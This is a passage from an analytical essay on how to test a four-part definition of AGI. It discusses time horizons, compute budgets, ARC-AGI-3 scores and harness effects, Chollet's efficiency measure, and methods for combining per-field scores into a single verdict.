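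But the doubling time does depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Human time isn't an even scale of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

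A one-week time horizon doesn't make GPT-6 Astra a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense. The horizon is based on tasks from a few related fields, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. It also compares the AI with people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, who take longer than someone who knows the project well. For the four-part test, the horizon is good evidence of how long a software task can be before an AI is likely to fail, but the tester still has to find out what resources each success used.

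### Efficiency and price

Time horizons don't measure the resources a machine uses, but a tester can measure them directly. Suppose an AI model and several human experts choose experiments for the same research problem, and the same coding agent writes the code for all of them. If the model reaches an equally good answer with half the computation that the best expert's experiments needed, it is twice as efficient in its use of computation.

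But such a result would cover only one field and one resource. A complete budget would also include the cost of the model's own reasoning and the experts' wages.

A verdict based on money also needs a date, because the price of computation changes. Suppose the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold every year. A system that costs five times as much as an expert fails today, but it would pass within a year without getting any better at the work. The tester should record how much computation the system used as well as the price, so that others can recalculate the cost later.

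Cheaper computation, however, lowers only part of the cost. If the price of an attempt in the cost example fell from $50 to $5, the cost of a success would fall by only 30%, from $375 to about $263, because the $100 check would cost as much as before. For work like this, better accuracy or quicker checking would save more than another fall in the price of computing.

### Do present systems read and compute too much?

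Some researchers think present systems are too wasteful to count as generally intelligent, whatever their price. Joscha Bach, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query. He would expect it to be "much more compact than us" and to have read far less than people have, but to learn and reason much better.

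Language models train on much more text than a person could read in a lifetime. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, trained on roughly 300 billion word fragments. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to read that much, and later models have trained on far more.

Bach's point is only partly convincing as an objection to calling these systems AGI under the four-part definition. He asks for more efficiency than people have, whereas the definition requires expert work within a stated budget. A developer pays for the model's reading once, and millions of users share the result. If the share of that cost comes to $10 a task, a client has little reason to mind that the model read more than any human could. The computing power for each query matters more, because someone has to pay for it every time, but the price of the task already includes it.

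The objection is much stronger for fields where there is little to read. Bennett argues that a model which needs many examples learns slowly and also handles unusual cases badly, since these by definition have few examples. Experienced bookbinders have seen perhaps a few thousand books, and a new craft or scientific instrument may come with one manual and a week of practice. In such fields the budget has to limit data as well as money, because buying more computation can't make up for text that nobody has written.

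## Testing whether a system can learn a new field

The test measures a system's ability to learn only in fields that are new to it, because its skills in fields where it is already an expert may all come from training.

### Why a high score doesn't show learning

A student who has memorised last year's tax exam can score as well on it as one who understands tax law, so telling them apart requires a new exam.

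*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest ARC-AGI test, describes how AI developers can produce the same effect on a huge scale without storing any single answer. A developer has a model invent more puzzles like those on the test and solve them, checks the solutions by computer, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, almost everything on the real test resembles something from training, so the model has little left to work out.

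The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Both tests show a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns each pair's first grid into its second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzle files use numbers for the colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly wrote "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. Gemini had evidently trained on plenty of ARC material, though it is unclear from this how much the training raised its score.

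So a tester needs fields that are new to the system, which are hard to find when developers train on much of what people have published. Some fields appear after training ends, like the new tax code or laboratory instrument mentioned earlier. In others, people teach by demonstration or keep their knowledge private, as in a craft with few manuals or one company's way of running its plant. The tester should also test the system before it studies anything, since a system that scores 90 straight away already knew the field. A rise from 10 before studying to 95 afterwards would show that the system had learned something.

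### When the learning happens

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. After release the weights usually stay fixed, but the model can still learn within a session from its context, the text it can take into account at once. That text might include a manual, a teacher's corrections or the results of its own attempts. Learning lasts if what the system learned on Monday still helps it in a new session on Friday, either because its weights changed or because it saved notes and can find them again.

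*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for playing unfamiliar games that relies heavily on saved notes. The agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves. They write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and some reusable scripts to files, which remain available after the context fills up and a new one begins. No weights are trained on the test games.

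Learning during training can't meet the learning condition by itself, because it ends before the test begins. If programmers retrain the model during the test, that doesn't count either, under the rule in the roadmap by Adams and colleagues. But the system may retrain itself within the budget.

Learning within a session can be enough if the study and the work both fit in it. Whether the system also needs to retain what it learns depends on how many jobs the budget covers. Suppose an apprentice takes 400 hours to learn bookbinding and then 10 hours to bind each book. Learning the craft and binding a hundred books takes 1,400 hours. A system that learns and works at the same pace but forgets everything after each book needs 41,000 hours. If it keeps good notes and can relearn the craft from them in 5 hours, the total falls to about 1,900 hours.

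A budget for one book would hide this difference. Employers expect someone who learns a field to do more than one job in it, so the tester should set a series of jobs in separate sessions, with one budget for the whole series. GPT-5 scored zero for lasting memory. A system without that ability would pass only if it could relearn the field using very few resources. Notes and changed weights should both count as memory, because the definition concerns what a system can do, not how it stores what it knows.

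### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed a way to measure learning in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For one task and one course, it comes down to this:

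Efficiency = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level that the system reaches, such as the expert score.
- Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it began to practise.
- Experience is the relevant information that the practice cases offered. A repeated case adds nothing if the system learned from it the first time, but it counts again if the system didn't.
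- Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that the system had to work out, because neither its priors nor the simplest explanation of the practice cases supplied it.

The "solution" here is the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and Chollet expresses the other quantities as fractions of its length.

Suppose system A reaches the expert score in tax law after 20 practice returns, and system B reaches it after 20 million. A is a million times as efficient by number of returns. The gap is much smaller on Chollet's measure, because most of B's returns repeat one another.

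Suppose systems A and B each began with 10% of the solution. A's 20 practice returns supplied another 30%, so A had to work out the remaining 60%. B's practice returns covered nearly every situation and supplied 85%, so B had to work out only 5%. System C also needed just 20 practice returns, but its developer had trained it on millions of others before the test. All three systems reach the same score, so skill counts as 1 for each.

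| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice returns | 20 | 20 million | 20 |
| Priors | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| Experience | 30% | 85% | 10% |
| Left to work out | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Efficiency | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 |

A is about 28 times as efficient as B, and the gap would widen if B had to see the same information many times to learn it. C gets the same result as B. A tester who only counted practice cases would wrongly conclude that C learns as well as A.

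Nobody can calculate these percentages for a real system, because that would require finding the shortest program, which is impossible here just as it is for universal intelligence. The ARC tests are instead designed to control priors by using puzzles that rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. Practically everyone has this knowledge from early childhood.

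The four-part definition doesn't need the percentages either, because it can limit practice instead. With a budget of 50 practice returns, A passes and B fails. C also passes, but tax law doesn't count as a new field for C. The limit matters even more in bookbinding, where nobody could supply B with 20 million books to practise on.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would make learning the whole goal. Their February 2026 paper defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. An SAI doesn't have to be good at all these tasks at once. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and see no reason why an AI that predicts protein structures should also do laundry.

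Definitions of AGI differ on two questions. One is whether the system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count: all tasks, important ones, ones humans can do, or important ones humans can do. The definition in OpenAI's charter is about what a system can do, and Chollet's is about what it can learn. The four-part definition requires both, since the system has to learn some fields during the test and then do expert work in them.

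They also require a useful definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A feasible definition is one that a system could meet in theory. To be consistent, a definition that claims to be general has to be general in some meaningful way. An assessable definition provides a clear way to measure progress. They find universal intelligence infeasible and the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess. They find the definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet inconsistent because both treat the range of human abilities as general.

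The requirements are sensible, but Goldfeder and colleagues apply them unevenly. Chollet's measure fails them only because of the word "general", which he could drop without changing how the measure works. Goldfeder and colleagues also fault Morris and colleagues for putting performance ahead of adaptation, although the Levels of AGI scale also requires learning new skills. The four-part definition seems to meet all three requirements if the list of fields is finite, fixed in advance and openly based on human work.

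The paper's best argument for focusing on learning is that the number of possible skills is unlimited, so nobody could test them all. A tester could instead draw ten new fields at random and measure how long the system takes to learn each. This would save a lot of work if a system that learns those ten quickly also learns other fields quickly. But the abilities of present systems are so uneven that nobody should assume this without checking.

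### Is adaptation speed easy to measure?

Goldfeder and colleagues measure SAI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks. They think any definition based on learning has this clear metric, whereas definitions based on performance need an endless set of benchmarks. But a tester would still have to decide several things in order to measure that speed.

The tester first has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", which they leave undefined because they consider the exact definition largely separate from their argument. The definition doesn't affect their argument that researchers should build fast learners, but it can change which system counts as faster. Suppose system X learns a new bookkeeping program in 1 hour and a new patient-care routine in 100 hours, while system Y needs 10 hours for either.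 If the tasks count equally, Y is faster, with an average of 10 hours against 50.5. If bookkeeping gets 95% of the weight, X is faster, with an average of about 6 hours.

The tester also has to decide what score marks the end of learning. Depending on that score, a system that reaches 80 out of 100 in an hour and never improves could look faster or slower than one that takes a week to reach 95. The definition of SAI requires the system to exceed humans, so the score has to be above human performance. But then somebody has to measure human performance, and Goldfeder and colleagues object to anchoring benchmarks to it. The definition also doesn't provide a score for tasks that no human can do.

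How fast a system learns also depends on whether the tester measures time or experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human after about nine hours of training. In that time it played 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. AlphaZero therefore learned very quickly in terms of time, but very little from each game. Self-play also requires a perfect simulator, which is available for chess but not for nursing.

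Finally, testers have to know where the system started, or they will mistake C for A. Adaptation speed can still be useful, but choosing the tasks, the finishing line and the units involves much the same choices of fields, baseline and budget that the four-part test requires, so SAI is no easier to assess.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes these choices explicitly for one kind of task, turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or what the controls do. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, then sees what has changed. To win, it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

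To make the games new, the designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them. Half are for testing models through their developers' servers, and half are for a contest.

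The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level that the system completes:

Level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline gets a small bonus, capped so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

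Ten members of the public tried each game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't lower it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. A score of 100% is therefore well above the average person's, though the testers had no special training and weren't experts.

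When the test launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, and 0.18% for Anthropic's, Opus 4.7. By July, Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test.

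Later models have also come close to full marks. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
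| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models haven't kept up. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This fits the worry that a good score on a familiar kind of puzzle is weak evidence of an ability to learn. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires long memory and planning, so poor learning may not be the only reason for Inkling's low score.

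With the harness that gave the higher scores, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. The models seem either to understand a game or not, and when they do, they play about as efficiently as people. This is strong evidence that the best systems of late 2026 can learn small, unfamiliar things within a session.

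Success on the private games isn't conclusive, because developers could have trained their models on large numbers of similar games after seeing the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warned about this at the launch. Differences between the public and private games make this kind of preparation harder but don't rule it out. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2 adds a little evidence. The game came out after the model's training data ended, though people had already written a great deal about the original Slay the Spire.

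### What counts as the system

Nearly all of the gap between Astra's two scores comes from what each harness preserves between moves. The standard harness keeps the notes a model writes but discards its private reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long Astra thinks, but with the highest setting in both cases, Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

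With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. On games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% less text with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July. At that time, the harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings that customers get. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every provider keeps the comparison fair.

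Both are reasonable, because they measure different things. Someone deciding whether to rely on Astra will use it with its memory switched on, so 99.9% is the relevant score. Judging it by the standard harness is like judging an accountant who forgets their thinking after every line of a tax return and has only their own notes to go on. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with such notes, and the lower score reveals a weakness in Astra, whose notes left out things it needed later. That could matter on a job lasting months, or when one AI agent hands work to another.

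The choice can also change which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher best score.

A harness can do much more than preserve memory, and some of what it adds is the intelligence of the people who built it. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. In one version of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. This raised models that scored far below 100% on their own to 99%, without changing their weights. However, the result covers only the public games, and they reran low-scoring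 games with a stronger model and kept the better score.

Writing a program that models a game's rules is a good general method, like one a scientist might use, and a system that comes with this method deserves credit for the results. But if the system comes with advice about a particular game, a person has already done part of the learning. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solver, combat solver and planner for a single game. Those tools should count as Astra's work, even though the human testers had nothing similar, because experts in real fields use software too.

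In the four-part test, then, "the system" should mean the model together with its harness. The tester should freeze both before choosing the new fields, use the same combination in every field, and name both in the verdict. If an engineer adapts the harness to the bookbinding tasks after seeing them, the engineer has learned something about bookbinding, but the system may not have.

The tester also shouldn't combine the achievements of separate systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it, so finding the proof isn't one of Astra's abilities.

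### Why full marks don't prove AGI

ARC Prize said at the launch, and again after Astra's result, that saturating the test, or scoring too high to leave room for improvement, would not be proof of AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a hundred or so puzzle games can't establish that a system can learn every such skill.

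The four-part definition adds further reasons. Most of the games take people a few minutes, whereas a profession takes months or years to learn. The human baseline comes from members of the public who were also beginners, so nobody has compared the systems with experts. The games also give quick and reliable feedback, because players can see whether a level has ended, while a bookbinder may wait ten years to find out that the glue was wrong.

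Each game also starts afresh, so the test doesn't show whether a system remembers anything a week later. A tester could check this by bringing back an old game after a gap, or by changing one of its rules. Changing a rule would also help address an objection. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that human-like efficiency doesn't show whether a system's reasoning changes appropriately when the task or the evidence changes. If a key that used to move a block now rotates it, a system that adapts should revise its plan within a few moves.

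Counting actions also leaves out most of the budget. Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Even if only two people in ten can solve a game, paying people until one succeeds costs about $69 on average. So Astra passes easily if the budget limits actions, but fails if the budget limits spending to what it would cost to pay people.

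Some systems already learn with fewer resources. Frieder scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest with an open model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The contest uses different games from those in Astra's test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that this kind of learning doesn't require a data centre.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and target what the organisers call the "invention gap". It would be a harder test than ARC-AGI-3, but it wouldn't fix the main shortcoming for the four-part definition, which doesn't require invention in every field. Applying the definition needs a slower test, in which a system spends weeks learning a real trade from the materials that an apprentice gets, then does a series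 of jobs that experienced people judge without knowing who did them.

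## Combining the results into a verdict

After testing, the tester has to turn a table of the system's and the experts' scores in every field into one verdict. The definition requires success in every field, so the verdict depends on the system's weakest field. Most published indices average the results instead, which can rank a system that fails in one field above a system that succeeds in all of them.

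### Why the weakest field decides

Suppose the tester divides each score by the expert baseline, so that 1.0 means expert level, and compares two systems in three fields.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Translation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Nursing | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A has the higher mean, but only B meets the definition. A does less than a third as well as nurses, and its skill at tax returns doesn't make up for that. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, happens to give the right verdict here. But if A's nursing score were 0.5, its geometric mean would be 1.04 and A would wrongly pass.

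Averaging also requires scores on a shared scale. If the tester scores tax law by accuracy and the accountants get 92 returns out of 100 right, no system can score above 1.09, so A's 1.5 would have to come from another measure, such as speed, which has no such ceiling. A system that was a hundred times as fast as the experts in one field and useless in 49 others would average 2.0, or twice the expert level. The minimum avoids this problem because the tester only checks whether each score reaches the baseline for its own field.

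Averages are safer if the tester caps every score at 1.0. A's mean then falls to 0.77, and B's is exactly 1.0. A capped mean reaches 1.0 only if every field scores 1.0, so a tester who demands full marks reaches the same verdict as one who uses the minimum score. *A Definition of AGI* caps its ten scores, so its total is ambiguous only below 100%. A system that scores 90% could be slightly weak in every field or have no lasting memory.

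### The coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to that total because an average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate performance in all of them, and compares it to an engineered system whose weakest component limits the whole. He puts the usual averages into one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

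Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, n is their number, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls without limit. For system A, the ordinary mean is 1.10, the geometric mean 0.88, the harmonic mean 0.64 and the minimum 0.3.

Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) as p goes from −1 to 1, which he calculates as the area under a curve. He applied it to the ten abilities, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the total given earlier.

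| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary mean) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% mostly reflects an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a billionth instead would give about 8%, and using a hundredth would give about 39%.

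The coherence score is also very sensitive to small improvements in an ability that scores zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for storing memories, up from 0%. The ordinary mean rises by three points, to 61%, but by his formula the coherence score jumps from 24% to about 55%. He takes this as a sign that fixing the worst weakness matters most. That may be true of memory, but the formula would produce the same jump if any of the ten abilities rose from zero to 30%, however important it was.

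As further support, he points out that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a puzzle test's designers choose its difficulty, and scores on easier puzzles would have matched the ordinary mean instead.

Fourati rejects the minimum itself as impractical, since it changes only when the weakest ability improves. That is a fair criticism of the minimum as a measure of progress, because a system could double its scores in 49 fields out of 50 without changing the result. But the definition requires only a yes-or-no verdict, which doesn't depend on how much the other 49 scores improved. The tester can use the minimum for the verdict and publish the separate scores to show progress.

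The coherence score may also not rank failing systems sensibly. A system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth gets about 38%, which is less than a system that scores 40% on everything. Most employers would probably prefer the first system and work around its weakness.

### Field boundaries and bad luck

The verdict takes the minimum across fields, but the score within each field is an average over tasks, so the verdict depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between fields. Scores for the ten abilities have the same problem. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five subtests, including a zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the same five would be 19%.

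If the tester splits tax law into income tax and inheritance tax, the system can fail because of a weakness that its average score had hidden. With enough splitting, the experts would fail too, since every accountant handles some kind of return badly. A reasonable rule is to treat work as a separate field if clients would hire a different expert for it.

A system that meets the definition can also fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing the test in each of 50 fields, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To have a 90% chance overall, it would need a 99.8% chance in each field.

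More tasks per field would help, as would the looser rule from the forecasting example, which lets a system fall short of the experts by an amount too small to matter. The tester could also retest near misses with fresh tasks. Retests also give bad systems extra chances to pass, so the tester should fix the number of retests in advance and combine their results with the original ones rather than keep the better set.

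### Generality and capability

A system that fails may be weak in every field or strong in all but a few. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes separate measures for the two things that "general intelligence" usually combines: capability, which is how much an agent can do, and generality, which is how consistently it succeeds up to some level of difficulty.

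Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that each solve 15 of 24 problems. They count the second as more general because it solves the easy problems reliably and fails as they get harder, while the first fails every problem of one kind, including the easy ones. The first agent looks more general when the results are grouped by task, because it does moderately well on all six tasks, while the second does very well on some and fails two completely.

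To measure this, they plot an agent's success rate against difficulty. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve. They then multiply each success rate by its difficulty and call the area under that new curve M. Generality is the reciprocal of the spread:

Spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1 / spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Agent X solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent Y solves half the problems at every level, perhaps because it solves all the problems in half the fields and none in the others.

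| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (Ψ) | 5 | 5 |
| M | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

The two agents are equally capable, but X is as general as an agent can be. X is also more predictable, because if it can solve one problem, it can solve every easier one. A tester who knew that a system was like X could set only hard tasks.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, animals and machines. Among 496 people solving mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). On letter puzzles, two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall. But they were less general than most of the 48 humans, because they solved some hard puzzles and missed easy ones of other kinds. In a test based on learning from rewards, however, simple learning programs were about as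 capable as the human group and more general.

A program that can solve trivial problems in every field, but no harder ones, has perfect generality and is nearly useless. The four-part definition therefore needs to measure both capability and generality, and to require success in every field up to the difficulty of expert work. The two measures are most helpful for describing a system that has failed. Low capability with high generality suggests that the system needs to improve in every field, while high capability with low generality suggests that it has gaps a client could avoid.

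The main problem is finding one scale of difficulty that fits every field. A hard tax return and a hard nursing shift, for example, have no obvious common unit. Fithian found in an analysis of time horizons that human working time, a natural candidate, isn't an even scale of difficulty for AI.

### Can a few fields stand in for the rest?

Testing a system in every profession would be very expensive, so it would help if results in a few fields could predict results in the others. For people, they can to some extent, because someone who is good at one kind of mental task tends to be good at others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI models.

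He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. His method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, for example, one such sum captures 90% of the variation.

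In Krakauer's data, the first component also captured 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical studies of people. The share is high partly because newer models are better at everything. When he removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, it fell to 77%.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a change between periods. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer thinks developers had started to specialise after all following the same recipe of larger models and more data. But each of these figures comes from only seven models, and a later fall to 64%, on four benchmarks, comes from only four models. His own significance tests found a common factor in every group large enough to test and a second factor in none, so the evidence for a fall is suggestive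 at best.

Krakauer also subtracts the common component and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But most of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common component, so subtracting it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If they vary by similar amounts, their correlations have to average about −0.25. Some correlations, such as −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate science, are much stronger and may reflect a real trade-off.

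Larger studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. The work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. When Zhu held out each work benchmark in turn, a plain average of the other eleven predicted 77% of the variation in its scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods.

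A single score leaves out some information. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 models on an older leaderboard. A common factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted unseen answers better than a common factor alone. Who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. This is a good reason for one tester to run every system under the same conditions.

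Even a strong common factor can't replace the minimum, because correlations describe how models differ from each other, not how good they are. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 in tax law and 5, 6 and 7 in bookbinding. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation, yet all three models are bad at bookbinding. If every model scored zero in bookbinding, the field would have no variation and would drop out of the analysis. The benchmarks in these studies are also mostly tests that a model can take at a computer, so they provide little evidence about physical work such as plumbing.

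### What a random sample of fields can show

A tester who can't test every field can draw some at random. Suppose the system would fail in 5% of all fields. The chance that 60 randomly drawn fields include none of those is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if the system passes in all 60, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 5% of fields. After n passes and no failures, the upper limit on the share of fields where it fails is about 3/n, at the same confidence.

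| Fields passed, with no failures | Largest share of fields that could still fail, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit never reaches zero, so sampling can't establish success in every field if the list is endless. A finite list helps, but the tester would still have to sample most of it. If the list has 200 fields and the system passes in all 60 that are tested, as many as eight of the other 140 could still be failures at the same confidence. To be 95% confident that there are none, the tester would have to test 190. A single clear failure, however, shows that the system doesn't meet the definition.

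These figures assume that testers draw the fields at random. Testers will be tempted to use fields that already have good benchmarks, but developers have probably trained their systems hardest on those fields. Sixty passes there would be weak evidence about performance on the rest of the list.

### Does the verdict depend on the weights?

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, defines AGI relative to the tasks, their weights, the scoring method and the budget. Once these are fixed, a system is an AGI if it meets nine requirements, including succeeding on most tasks, improving with practice, coping with small changes to a task and accurately judging its own chances of success.

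Majumdar uses two overall scores, the weighted mean and a "tail-robust" score, which is the highest score the system reaches or exceeds on all but a small share, δ, of tasks. Suppose a system scores 1.5 in 97 of 100 equally weighted fields and 0.3 in the other three. Its mean is 1.46. If δ is 5%, its tail-robust score is 1.5, because the three weak fields fall within the tolerated share. If δ is 2%, they don't, and the score drops to 0.3.

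The tail-robust score suits someone who can accept a few failures and knows how many. It doesn't fit "any field" unless the tester sets δ to zero on a finite list, which makes the score the same as the minimum.

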